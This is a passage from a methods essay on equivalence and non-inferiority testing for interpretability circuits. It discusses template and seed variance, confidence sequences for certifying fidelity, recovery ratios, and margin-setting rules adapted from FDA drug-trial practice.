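| This circuit matches this network on prompts from this generator | a prompt |
| This circuit matches this network on the task, however people word it | a template |
| Networks trained in this way contain a circuit that matches them | a network trained from a new random seed |
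| This discovery method finds circuits that match the network | a circuit found afresh on new data |

Knopov and Shvai show how much a mistaken choice of observations can distort an equivalence test. Their main example is Knopov's earlier comparison of two training methods for an image model. The measure was how well a model distinguishes images like those it was trained on from other kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages were 0.7022 and 0.7079, a difference smaller than the chosen margin of 0.01, and each model was scored on more than 60,000 images. But Knopov had trained only two models with each method. With training runs as the observations, the 90% interval for the difference ran from -0.032 to 0.043, too wide to show equivalence within that margin.

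More images would hardly have helped. The variance of one method's average over n runs, each scored on its own sample of images, is (σ² + v)/n, where σ² is the variance between training runs and v is the variance due to the sample of images. Extra images reduce only v, which was about 14% of the estimated total here. In simulations matched to these runs, a test with two runs per method established equivalence about 3% of the time even when the methods were identical. The researcher would have needed about 12 runs per method for 80% power, but that number is very uncertain because the variance was estimated from so few runs.

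Knopov and Shvai also simulated the common shortcut of resampling the images and treating the trained models as fixed. When the runs varied substantially, the 95% intervals contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time, and adding more runs did not help.

The same applies to templates in circuit evaluation. Wang and colleagues' prompts come from only 15 templates. Suppose the 200 prompts in the running example come from 10 templates, 20 from each, and that 30% of the variance in d(x) is between templates. The variance of the mean is 0.3/10 + 0.7/200 = 0.0335, about the same as for 30 independent prompts. Using the 10 template averages as the observations widens the 90% interval to [-0.54, 0.14], and the circuit no longer passes the equivalence test at δ = 0.5. The narrower interval is still correct for a claim about those 10 templates alone.

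Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) give direct evidence that templates matter this much. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Since people can word a task in endlessly many ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit for a whole task. At the least, a test on a handful of templates supports a claim about only those templates.

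The discovery procedure also adds variation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561 (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either).

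| How Méloux and colleagues varied the data | Mean Jaccard index | Share of prompts on which circuit and network gave different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating new datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Averaging can explain why paraphrasing did the least damage despite the evidence on templates. Méloux and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset before choosing edges, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, where differences between templates can't average out. Wu and colleagues also developed a discovery method whose circuits overlapped at least as much under resampling as those from the method Méloux and colleagues had studied. Some of the instability therefore comes from the discovery method rather than the network.

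Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Overlap can't replace an equivalence test, because two circuits with few common edges may still have similar scores. Also, 100 resamples of one dataset are not 100 independent observations. To support the most general claim in the table above, a researcher would have to repeat the discovery on separate datasets, measure the mean of d(x) for each resulting circuit on new prompts, and treat those means as the sample.

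### Certifying agreement while the experiment runs

TOST also requires the researcher to fix n in advance. If they instead keep adding 100 prompts at a time and stop as soon as the interval fits inside the margin, each check is another chance of a lucky result, so the error rate rises above α. Asiaee developed Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) for researchers who check results as they add prompts. CIF also does not assume that sample means are roughly normal, but the score must lie between 0 and 1.

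The researcher first specifies the average that the claim concerns. Let X be an input drawn from a distribution D, I an intervention drawn from a distribution Π, and Y(X, I) the resulting score. The target is

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

the mean score over both distributions. To test a causal abstraction, the researcher sets Y to 1 if the network and the simpler model give different outputs after matched interventions, and to 0 if they agree. θ is then the disagreement rate, and 1 - θ is the fidelity, which in this case is the interchange intervention accuracy. Certifying a fidelity of at least 0.90 means showing that the disagreement rate is no more than δ = 0.10. The burden of proof is the same as in TOST, and one direction is enough because a disagreement rate can't be too low.

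If the number of runs n is fixed, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the observed mean with a half-width of √(ln(2/α)/(2n)). The interval is valid for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. At α = 0.05, a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 runs.

Asiaee allows repeated looks at the data by using confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that are all valid at once. The simpler kind divides the error rate α among all possible sample sizes, and the interval after n runs gets αₙ = 6α/(π²n²), which sums to α over all n. Its half-width is √(ln(2/αₙ)/(2n)), or 0.070 after 2,000 runs. If the sample size were fixed at 2,000 in advance, the half-width would be 0.030, so allowing repeated looks more than doubles it.

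These Hoeffding intervals are wide because they ignore how much the scores vary. Asiaee's alternative is based on betting. For each candidate value q of the mean, a hypothetical gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below q. After each score Y, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y - q), where the gambler chose λ using only earlier scores. If q is the true mean, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The researcher therefore rules out q once the capital reaches 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. The values not yet ruled out form the confidence sequence.

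For example, suppose the network and the simpler model agree on every run and the candidate disagreement rate is 0.10. Asiaee keeps λ between -1/2 and 1/2, so the capital grows by at most 5% per run, and reaching 20 takes at least 62 runs. It actually takes 64, because the bets start at zero and take a few runs to reach the limit.

The researcher stops and certifies the claim as soon as a run brings the upper end of the interval for θ to δ or below. If the budget runs out first, the claim remains uncertified, but this doesn't show that it is false.

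Asiaee checked the method by repeating the evaluation 500 times in each of several settings and counting how often the sequence contained the true value. In the main text, coverage for the betting sequences ranges from 0.930 to 1.000. The appendix shows that the lowest figure comes from sequences with a nominal level of 90%, so it is above the required level. In that setting the researcher looks after every 10 runs and stops as soon as the interval excludes a value chosen in advance. With the same frequent looks, coverage was 0.966 at the 95% level and 0.992 at the 99% level. The Hoeffding sequences contained the true value every time, so they are wider than they need to be.

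### Compressed digit classifiers

Asiaee's main test compressed one 512-unit layer of the handwritten-digit classifier in four ways. One method merged units using fitted linear maps. The other three removed the units that varied least, units picked at random, or units picked by an earlier structured-pruning method. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image (a swap probability of 0.1), several compressed networks reached a certified fidelity of 0.90.

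| Compression | Units kept | Estimated fidelity | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1.000 | 64 | 889 |
| Removing the least variable units | 256 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merging units | 256 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Removing random units | 256 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |
| Merging units | 64 | 0.929 | 1,813 | over 10,000 |
| Removing the least variable units | 128 | 0.917 | 4,725 | over 10,000 |

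The minimum in the betting example is 64 runs, which even an uncompressed network needs. The compressed network needed only 64 because it agreed with the original on all of them. A network with a true disagreement rate of 1% would do this a little more than half of the time. A low number of runs therefore indicates good fidelity but can't be used to rank the best models.

Hoeffding sequences are also a weak baseline for scores that can only be 0 or 1. A researcher who fixes the number of runs in advance can use the binomial distribution and needs only 29 runs without a disagreement, because 0.9^29 is just below 0.05. Betting takes 64 runs because of Asiaee's limit on λ. Without the limit, a gambler could stake everything on agreement and also reach a capital of 20 after 29 runs, but would lose it all at the first disagreement.

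With a swap probability of 0.5, no compressed network reached a certified fidelity of 0.90, since even the best agreed with the original on only 69% of trials. The way of scoring disagreement also mattered at this swap probability. In a separate analysis, counting different outputs gave a fidelity of 0.674, while a measure based on the full output probabilities gave 0.578. The confidence sequences for the two measures did not overlap, although they did at swap probabilities of 0.2 and below.

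The structured-pruning result looks suspicious. The pruned network agreed with the original on about 10% of trials, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits, even when it kept 384 of the 512 units. Keeping 384 units chosen at random gave 98.8% agreement. This suggests a fault in how the pruned network was built rather than a weakness of pruning, and a confidence sequence does not detect such faults.

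### The indirect-object heads and clipped recovery

Asiaee's second test used GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task, with sets of 3 to 13 attention heads. The network runs on a corrupted prompt while the chosen heads receive the values they had on the original prompt. The recovery is the share of the lost score that this restores:

(patched score - corrupted score) / (original score - corrupted score).

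| Heads restored | Mean recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 |

Restoring the three heads that copy the name to the output shows that the answer passes through them. It doesn't show that three heads perform the task almost as well as thirteen, because the restored values come from a run of the whole network on the original prompt and already include the results of every earlier component's computation. A circuit that runs with the other heads ablated, like Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, has to compute the answer itself.

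CIF needs scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee replaces any recovery above 1 with 1, which hides overshoot. If a set of heads restores 90% of the lost score on half the prompts and 190% on the rest, the clipped mean is 0.95 but the true mean is 1.40. Certifying a clipped recovery of 0.90 is therefore a kind of non-inferiority test. Clipping can also make a good circuit look slightly deficient. If recovery varies around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the clipped mean is about 0.96, the same as for a circuit that falls 4% short on every prompt.

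To test for equivalence, a researcher can score each prompt by the distance between its recovery and 1, capped at 1, so that overshoot and shortfall both count against the circuit. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the signed difference d(x), clip it to a wide range such as -5 to 5, and sample prompts until the current interval of the confidence sequence lies entirely between -δ and δ. The half-width of a Hoeffding sequence grows with the range, so the running example would need about 13,000 prompts at δ = 0.5. By a rough calculation, a betting sequence would need only a few hundred, because the standard deviation is only a tenth of the range.

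### Looking for failures without biasing the average

Once failures appear, a researcher will want to try more interventions like the ones that caused them, but a plain average would then overstate the disagreement rate. CIF allows this search and corrects the average by weighting the scores. At each step, the researcher draws an intervention from Π with probability 1 - r and from a distribution aimed at likely failures with probability r. The researcher then multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. An intervention that is twice as likely under the mixture as under Π counts half as much each time, so the weighted average still estimates θ. No weight can exceed 1/(1 - r), which is about 1.43 at r = 0.3, the setting Asiaee mostly used.

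Targeted sampling brought little benefit. Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with two targeted schemes, one fixed in advance and one that learned from earlier failures, on five random seeds each. Showing that a poor model's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary sampling, 118 with the learning scheme and 201 with the fixed scheme. Certifying a fidelity of 0.90 for a borderline model took medians of 1,217, 3,800 and 1,708 runs, respectively. The learning scheme needed fewer runs than ordinary sampling on three of the five seeds for the poor model, which is weak evidence of an advantage. Targeted sampling may still be useful for collecting examples of failure, which these stopping times do not measure.

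### Choosing the best of many candidates

These guarantees assume that the researcher chose the claim before seeing the data. If a researcher evaluates many circuits and reports the best one, its score is probably due partly to luck. Asiaee's simplest correction is to divide α by the number of candidates. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each head gets an error rate of 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. At a fixed sample size, this makes a Hoeffding interval only about 1.5 times as wide, because the half-width depends on the logarithm of the error rate.

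The results for the digit classifier use an error rate of 0.05 for each model separately. Correcting for the 12 compressed networks in the main comparison would raise the betting threshold from 20 to 240 and the minimum number of runs from 64 to about 115.

To find out which of two candidates is better, a researcher can run both on the same inputs and interventions and analyse the difference in their scores. At a swap probability of 0.5, merging units gave a disagreement rate 3.3 percentage points lower than removing random units. The Hoeffding interval had a half-width of 6.7 points, so the difference could have been chance. The betting interval had a half-width of 1.6 points and excluded zero.

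A researcher can also avoid the correction by choosing a circuit on one set of prompts and testing it on another. This also removes the need to correct for the search that produced the circuit, in which an algorithm may have compared thousands of edges on the first set.

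## Setting the margin when the network's own score is noisy

The margins of 0.5 and 0.3 in the examples so far were arbitrary. A researcher who wants to justify δ will usually tie it to the network's own performance, for example by requiring a circuit to keep 80% of the network's score. But the researcher can only estimate that score, and any error in the estimate carries over into the margin.

Measuring what the network achieves also requires a baseline. The corrupted-baseline score b(x) is the network's score on a corrupted copy of prompt x. The gain on prompt x is g(x) = m(x) - b(x), and G is the true mean gain over all the prompts the claim covers. A circuit that keeps at least 80% of the gain falls short of the network by at most 0.2 × G.

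In the running example, suppose the researcher first ran the network alone on 50 prompts and their corrupted copies. The baseline averaged 0, and the gain had a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so the standard error of the mean gain was 2.1/√50, or about 0.3. The researcher then compared the circuit with the network on 200 new prompts. As before, the mean of d(x) was -0.2, with a standard error of 0.07.

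### Where the noise comes from

Different prompts give different gains, so the mean gain depends on which prompts the researcher drew. It varies more when the prompts reuse a few templates, as it did for d(x). If the 50 prompts came from 5 templates and 30% of the variance in g(x) were between templates, the standard error would be 0.57 rather than 0.3.

Repeated runs on a single prompt can also differ. A logit difference comes from one pass through the network, so it is the same every time apart from rounding. But some tasks score text that the network writes, and researchers often sample each word partly at random, using a setting called the temperature to control how random the choice is. Suppose a network has an 80% chance of solving each problem in a set. Two separate attempts then have different outcomes on an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the problems, so even an identical circuit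 would seem to disagree with the network on nearly a third of them. Averaging several attempts per problem reduces this noise. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, but slightly changes the behaviour being studied.

Training seeds matter only if the claim covers every network trained in the same way. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained small language models that send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks. They trained five designs for choosing the sub-networks, each from three seeds. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 34 for every design, but its standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.03 to 0.25 across designs. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but an eightfold range suggests that researchers shouldn't reuse a noise estimate from a different network.

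The corrupted baseline also adds noise, because each corrupted copy is one of many that the researcher could have made. If m(x) and b(x) vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 each, their difference, the gain, has a standard deviation of 2.1. If the variation in b(x) comes entirely from the choice of copy, averaging ten copies per prompt would cut the standard deviation of the gain to about 1.6. Changing the kind of corruption can change G itself, and averaging over more prompts will not remove that change.

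### Recovery ratios when the gap is small

Asiaee's recovery ratio is the circuit's gain divided by the network's:

r(x) = (c(x) - b(x)) / (m(x) - b(x)) = 1 + d(x)/g(x).

The trouble is that g(x) can be close to zero. In each row of this table, the circuit scores exactly 0.2 below the network.

| Network's gain | Circuit's gain | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.1 | -0.1 | -100% |
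| -0.1 | -0.3 | 300% |

In the last row, the network happens to score higher on the corrupted prompt than on the original. The circuit scores even lower than the network, yet it appears to recover three times the gain.

A few prompts with gains near zero can dominate the average recovery. If the gains follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 2.1, about 3 prompts in 200 have a gain within 0.1 of zero. A single prompt with a gain of 0.05 and a difference of -1 has a recovery of -1,900%, which lowers the mean over 200 prompts by 10 percentage points. Adding prompts doesn't help, because a larger sample will usually include gains even closer to zero. Asiaee's clipping, which keeps each recovery between 0 and 1, limits how much any one prompt can change the mean, but the clipped value on a prompt with almost no gain still depends mostly on noise.

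*Making two action heads agree* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio for robot-control networks. Each network has two output branches that predict the same movement in different coordinates. When there are two valid routes round an obstacle, the branches may choose different ones. Sun and colleagues measured how much more often the branches agree than they would by chance, then divided this effect by a ceiling that depends on how varied each branch's choices are. In one group of networks, the branches almost always took a single route, and the effect and the ceiling were both 0.022, so the ratio was 100%. In another group, the branches used both routes and coordinated them. The effect was 0.471 and the ceiling 0.481, for a ratio of 98%. Ranking by the ratio alone would put the first group higher, although its networks had hardly any choices to coordinate.

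Sun and colleagues therefore report the effect and the ceiling as well as the ratio. They average each over all conditions before dividing, and leave the ratio undefined when the ceiling is zero. The same practice suits circuits. In the running example, the ratio of the mean gains is 2.8/3.0, or 93%, and no single prompt can change it much. The ratio still isn't meaningful if G may be zero. If the estimated gain is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.3, the researcher hasn't shown that the network performs the task, so there is no clear gain for a circuit to recover.

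### A share of the estimated gain

Researchers can set δ in several ways, and these respond differently to a noisy reference.

| Rule | Formula | δ in the example | Effect of a noisier reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the estimated gain | 0.2 × estimate | 0.60 | δ becomes less reliable |
| Share of the lower confidence limit | 0.2 × (estimate - 1.96 standard errors) | 0.48 | δ shrinks |
| Synthesis | tests the 80% share directly | no fixed δ | the test becomes stricter |
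| Multiple of the reference's standard deviation | k × standard deviation | 0.42 at k = 0.2 | δ grows |
| Calibration | between a noise floor and the weakest real effect | depends on the controls | less room for δ |

Setting the margin as a share of an estimated gain is the only one of these methods with a close counterpart in work on circuits. Asiaee certified that sets of attention heads recovered at least 90% of the lost score. The lower-limit and synthesis methods come from drug trials, and reference scaling comes from tests of generic drugs. Interpretability researchers do not appear to have applied any of these three to circuits or causal abstractions. The examples of calibration below come from robot control, language-model training and probes of language models.

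The simplest rule multiplies the estimated gain by the share that the circuit may lose, so δ = 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6. Medical statisticians call this the point-estimate method, according to *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*, a review of published trials. The circuit in the running example passes because the 90% interval for its mean difference, -0.32 to -0.08, is well within this margin.

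The rule treats the estimated gain of 3.0 as exact. If the true gain were 2.4, two standard errors lower, a margin of 0.6 would pass circuits that keep only 75% of it. Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025) confirm in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* that this method does not hold the error rate at its nominal level. For the running example, their formula gives a 10% chance of passing a circuit that keeps exactly 80% of the gain, although α is 0.05.

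Using 2,000 prompts in the comparison instead of 200 raises the error rate to 28%. The extra prompts narrow the interval for d(x), but the margin is still estimated from the first 50 prompts, so its error doesn't shrink. As the number of comparison prompts grows, the error rate would approach 50%, because the result would depend only on whether the researcher had overestimated the gain.

A share also depends on the scale of the score, so the researcher has to choose the scale before choosing the share. If only the two names are possible, a logit difference of 3.0 gives the right name a probability of 95%, compared with 50% for an even guess. A circuit that keeps 80% of this gain in probability gives the right name a probability of 86%. This corresponds to a logit difference of 1.83, so the circuit has lost 39% of the logit difference.

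### A share of the lower confidence limit

Drug regulators have dealt with noisy references for decades. When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so a trial compares the new drug with the existing one. The investigators want to show that the new drug keeps enough of the existing drug's effect, but without a placebo group they can't measure that effect and have to estimate it from older trials.

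The FDA's final guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), recommends basing the margin on a confidence limit. Investigators pool older trials of the existing drug and compute a 95% confidence interval for its effect. The end of the interval nearer zero becomes M1, a cautious estimate of the whole effect. They then use clinical judgement to choose M2, the largest acceptable loss of that effect, which can't exceed M1. The new drug passes if the 95% interval from the new trial excludes a loss as large as M2. Statisticians call this the 95-95 method because it uses two 95% intervals.

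The guidance gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Older trials had shown that its competitor, streptokinase, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1. The FDA required a new drug to keep at least half of the benefit, so investigators had to show that mortality under reteplase was less than 1.05 points (half of 2.1) higher than under streptokinase, and they did.

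For the circuit, the lower limit of the gain is 3.0 - 1.96 × 0.3 = 2.41, so δ = 0.2 × 2.41 = 0.48, and the circuit still passes. If the 50 prompts came from five templates and the standard error were 0.57, δ would be 0.38. A less precise measurement of the gain therefore gives a stricter margin. Measuring the gain on 500 prompts would give a δ of 0.56.

Good circuits fail more often with this method because it allows for both an unlucky estimate of the gain and an unlucky comparison, which are unlikely to occur together. In the running example, a circuit that keeps exactly 80% of the gain would pass only about 0.6% of the time, far below the permitted 5%. If the standard error of the gain exceeded 1.53, the lower limit would be negative and no circuit could pass.

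A lower limit doesn't determine what share a circuit may lose. The protocol for a trial of antibiotics in heart surgery, *Multicentre, adaptive, double-blind, three-arm, placebo-controlled, non-inferiority trial examining antimicrobial prophylaxis duration*, cites earlier trials in which antibiotics lowered the infection rate by 15.8 percentage points, with a lower limit of 8.1. The investigators considered a loss of 8.1 points unacceptable, and clinical experts agreed on a margin of 2.5.

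In heart-disease trials, investigators usually set M2 at half of M1. The FDA explains that a stricter requirement would often make a trial too large to run. Adding prompts is much easier than recruiting patients, so sample size is a poor reason for letting a circuit lose half of the gain.

### Testing the share directly

The synthesis method avoids a separate margin. If the circuit keeps more than 80% of the gain, then c - b > 0.8(m - b), where the letters now stand for mean scores. Rearranging gives

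c - 0.8m - 0.2b > 0.

The researcher estimates the left-hand side and tests whether it is above zero. It equals the mean of d(x) plus 0.2 times the mean gain, so the estimate is -0.2 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.4. The two parts come from separate prompts, so their errors are uncorrelated and the standard error is

√(0.07² + (0.2 × 0.3)²) ≈ 0.09.

The estimate is more than four standard errors above zero, so the circuit passes. To show equivalence, the researcher must also rule out an excess by testing whether c - 1.2m + 0.2b is below zero. Here that estimate is about -0.8, with the same standard error.

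The test doesn't divide by the gain, so a small gain can't produce absurd values. If the true gain is zero or negative, no circuit can satisfy both inequalities, which is the right result for a network that doesn't perform the task. The shortfall test alone is less safe, because a circuit that only matches the baseline would satisfy it when the gain is negative.

The FDA points out that the two methods differ only in how they combine the standard errors. The 95-95 method in effect adds them, which gives 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.13 in the example, while synthesis takes the square root of the sum of their squares. The following rates assume a true gain of 3.0, fresh samples of 50 and 200 prompts each time, and a shortfall test at α = 0.05. (Drug trials normally use 0.025.)

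| Method | Chance of passing a circuit that keeps exactly 80% | Chance of passing a circuit that keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the estimated gain | 10% | 98% |
| Share of the lower limit | 0.6% | 76% |
| Synthesis | 5% | 94% |

Olivas-Martinez and colleagues express all three with one test statistic. Let f be the share to keep, d̄ the mean difference, ḡ the mean gain, and SE(d) and SE(g) their standard errors. With signs adapted to scores where higher is better, the statistic is

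T = (d̄ + (1 - f)ḡ) / √(SE(d)² + u²(1 - f)²SE(g)²).

Setting u to 0 treats the gain as exact, and setting it to 1 gives the synthesis method. Values above 1 make the test even stricter. The 95-95 method sets u to 0 but first reduces ḡ by 1.96 standard errors.

A disadvantage of synthesis is that the largest permitted difference is not known in advance. Requiring a share of 80% may sound reasonable beforehand, but less so if the gain turns out to be 10, which makes the permitted shortfall 2. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* addresses a related problem in medicine, where the standard treatment may perform better or worse than expected. Its non-inferiority frontier is a curve that assigns a margin to each possible result for the standard treatment, so investigators fix a rule before the trial instead of a single margin.

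One way to draw such a curve for a network's accuracy is to apply an arcsine transformation, arcsin(√p), to each accuracy p and allow the same loss everywhere on the transformed scale. If a circuit may lose 5 percentage points when the network's accuracy is 90%, it may then lose 7.5 points at 60% but only 2.1 at 99%. The transformation makes the sampling error nearly the same at every accuracy, so the number of prompts needed stays nearly constant. For a logit difference, a researcher might allow a loss of 20% of the gain, up to a maximum of 0.5.

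### Constancy, and why a network can run again

Both the 95-95 method and synthesis assume that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Medical statisticians call this the constancy assumption, and they can't check it in the new trial without a placebo group. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* gives the hypothetical case of a vaccine that is 95% effective over two months and 88% effective over six. If the old trial lasted two months and the new one lasts six, a margin based on the old result is too wide.

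Constancy can hold on one scale and fail on another. The FDA describes four hypothetical studies in which a drug cuts the failure rate by a quarter each time. In one study the rate falls from 20% to 15%, an absolute effect of 5 points, and in another it falls from 80% to 60%, an effect of 20 points. An absolute margin of 20 points, taken from the second study, would be four times the drug's whole effect in the first. The same problem occurred to a lesser degree with streptokinase. Deaths among patients on placebo were falling over time, so the same relative benefit saved fewer lives, and developers of later clot-dissolving drugs used relative margins.

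A circuit researcher who takes the reference from a published paper makes the constancy assumption. Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on their prompts. The difference may be much smaller on prompts that use longer sentences or swap the names in a different way. If it were 0.5, a margin of 20% of 3.56, which is 0.71, would be larger than the network's entire logit difference on the new prompts.

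But a circuit researcher rarely needs the assumption, because the network is still available and nobody is harmed by a corrupted prompt. The researcher can run the intact network, the corrupted baseline and the circuit on the same prompts and compute

s(x) = c(x) - 0.8m(x) - 0.2b(x)

for each one. A one-sample t-test of whether the mean of s(x) is above zero is then a synthesis test with no historical data. All three scores come from the same prompts, so the old gain no longer has to match the new one. A claim about other kinds of prompts would bring the assumption back.

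Combining the gain and the difference into s(x) for each prompt also accounts for correlation between their errors. Suppose the gain and the difference have standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.0 on the 200 prompts. If they are uncorrelated, the standard error of the mean of s(x) is 0.077. If the circuit tends to fall further short where the network's gain is larger, with a correlation of -0.5, the standard error is 0.061. With a correlation of +0.5, it is 0.089. The standard deviation of s(x) already includes the effect of the correlation, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it separately.

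Some drug trials achieve the same thing by adding a placebo group where ethical. The European Medicines Agency recommends one wherever possible, according to *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials*. Investigators can then define the margin as a fraction of the effect they measure in the trial, or as a plain difference between the two drugs.

The reference should also be the whole network every time. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes "biocreep", in which drugs can become gradually less effective because each new one is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. The same could happen to a researcher who prunes a circuit in stages and compares each version only with the one before it. If each version keeps 80% of the previous version's gain, the third keeps only 51% of the network's gain.

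### Margins that widen with noise

Drug regulators sometimes do the opposite and widen the margin when the reference is noisy. If a drug's absorption varies greatly when the same person takes it twice, even the original would often fail a strict comparison with itself. Reference-scaled bioequivalence lets a generic differ more from the original when the original is more variable. In the simplest form, the margin is δ = k × s, where s is the standard deviation of the reference and k is a constant chosen in advance.

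With k = 0.2 and s = 2.1, the circuit's margin δ would be 0.42. If the gains varied twice as much, δ would double to 0.84, whereas the margin from the lower confidence limit would fall from 0.48 to 0.37. The margins move in opposite directions because δ is a multiple of the standard deviation, while the confidence limit subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the mean. The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, which more data won't eliminate. The standard error measures how precisely the researcher knows the mean, so it shrinks as prompts are added.

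Reference scaling doesn't carry over perfectly from drugs to networks. In a bioequivalence trial, it uses the variation between doses in the same person. The closest equivalent for a network is variation between repeated runs on the same prompt, which is zero for a logit difference, so the margin would be zero too. Variation between prompts is more like variation between patients. If the margin depended on it, a researcher could widen the margin by mixing easy prompts with hard ones, which wouldn't make the circuit more faithful. Reference scaling makes more sense for sampled text or for claims about many training seeds, where the network's own results differ between repeats.

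Some researchers outside interpretability already scale differences by a standard deviation. In *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks*, Wei, Chen and Stinis (2025) compare networks that solve physical equations and report Glass's delta, the mean difference divided by the reference group's standard deviation. Requiring Glass's delta to stay below 0.2 would set the margin δ to 0.2 standard deviations.

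### Between a noise floor and the weakest real effect

To calibrate δ, researchers first measure controls whose true difference is known to be zero, which shows how large a difference noise can produce. They then measure the smallest difference that everyone would accept as real, and set δ between the two.

Sun and colleagues did this for coordination between the two branches of their robot-control networks. They used controls in which the branches provably couldn't coordinate. For each control, they expressed the measured effect as a fraction of its ceiling and added 1.645 standard errors to its absolute value. The largest result was 1.44%, and the weakest mechanism they treated as real had an effect of 5.93%. They set δ at 2%.

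The two measurements leave much of the choice open, since margins of 3% or 5% would also lie between them. A value near the noise floor is the cautious choice, because a mechanism with half the effect of the weakest one, about 3%, would still count as different from zero. Sun and colleagues call the 2% margin prespecified but also justify it by the controls' results. Every control passes at 2% because 1.44% is smaller, so those passes don't provide independent evidence for the theory, as new controls would.

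Ternovtsii and Bilak had a narrower range to choose a margin from. They allowed a difference of 0.03 in loss, the quantity that training minimises, which is about one point of perplexity. Two runs of the same design with different seeds differed by 0.013, and the largest difference between designs was 0.023. All ten comparisons between the five designs passed. The control, which ought to fail, was a standard router with about five times as many routing parameters, and its loss was 0.033 lower than the best design's. The confidence intervals typically extended about 0.008 either side of the measured difference, so a margin much above 0.04 would probably have let this router pass too. They computed the intervals by resampling batches of text rather than training runs, so each pass applies only to the particular trained models compared.

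Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, uses two thresholds instead of one. He trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect errors that a language model's confidence did not reveal. Random, shuffled and underpowered probes scored up to about 0.15, and probes on a family of healthy models scored 0.21 or higher. Scores between these values count as indeterminate. An equivalence test could have a similar middle zone, in which the researcher reports neither agreement nor a real difference.

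Carmichael also shows that a low noise floor, meaning little variation between seeds, doesn't mean a measurement could have detected an effect. In one model, probes with too little training data gave nearly the same low score from every seed, and the signal appeared only when he used more data.

For a circuit, a researcher could run the same circuit twice, filling the ablated parts with values from different corrupted prompts each time. The true mean difference between the runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The researcher could then remove a minor component that earlier experiments have shown to matter and measure the effect. If the noise were 0.12 and the effect 0.5, a margin of δ = 0.25 would be sensible. If the effect were only 0.1, no margin would separate it from the noise, and the researcher would need more prompts.

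### A model that does nothing

Whichever rule sets δ, the researcher also needs to check that δ is no larger than G. If the entire network is ablated, the resulting empty circuit scores the same as the corrupted baseline, so its mean difference from the network is -G. If δ is larger than G, this empty circuit counts as equivalent to the network and will pass the test given enough prompts.

For this reason the FDA never allows a margin larger than the existing drug's whole effect, even if doctors think a larger difference wouldn't matter to patients. A drug could meet that larger margin and have no effect at all. Two drugs can give similar results because neither works, a possibility US regulations have covered since 1985.

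Margins based on a share of the gain are safe as long as the estimate of the gain is sound, since 20% of a positive gain is always less than the gain itself. An absolute margin or a multiple of the standard deviation can exceed the gain. Suppose a network's gain on a harder task is only 0.3 and the standard deviation is still 2.1, so the reference-scaled margin is 0.42. On 2,000 prompts, the 90% interval for the empty circuit's difference would run from about -0.38 to -0.22, and the empty circuit would pass.

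Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, found that this problem is common in research that uses language models to simulate people. Such studies often ask whether a model's simulated answers show the same effect of some message or treatment as real people's answers. Shao and colleagues compared the models with a "zero reference", which predicts no effect every time. In the notation used here, a prediction of no effect passes when

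|ḡ| + 1.645 × SE(g) < δ,

where ḡ is now the effect measured in people. The researcher can check this before running any simulation.

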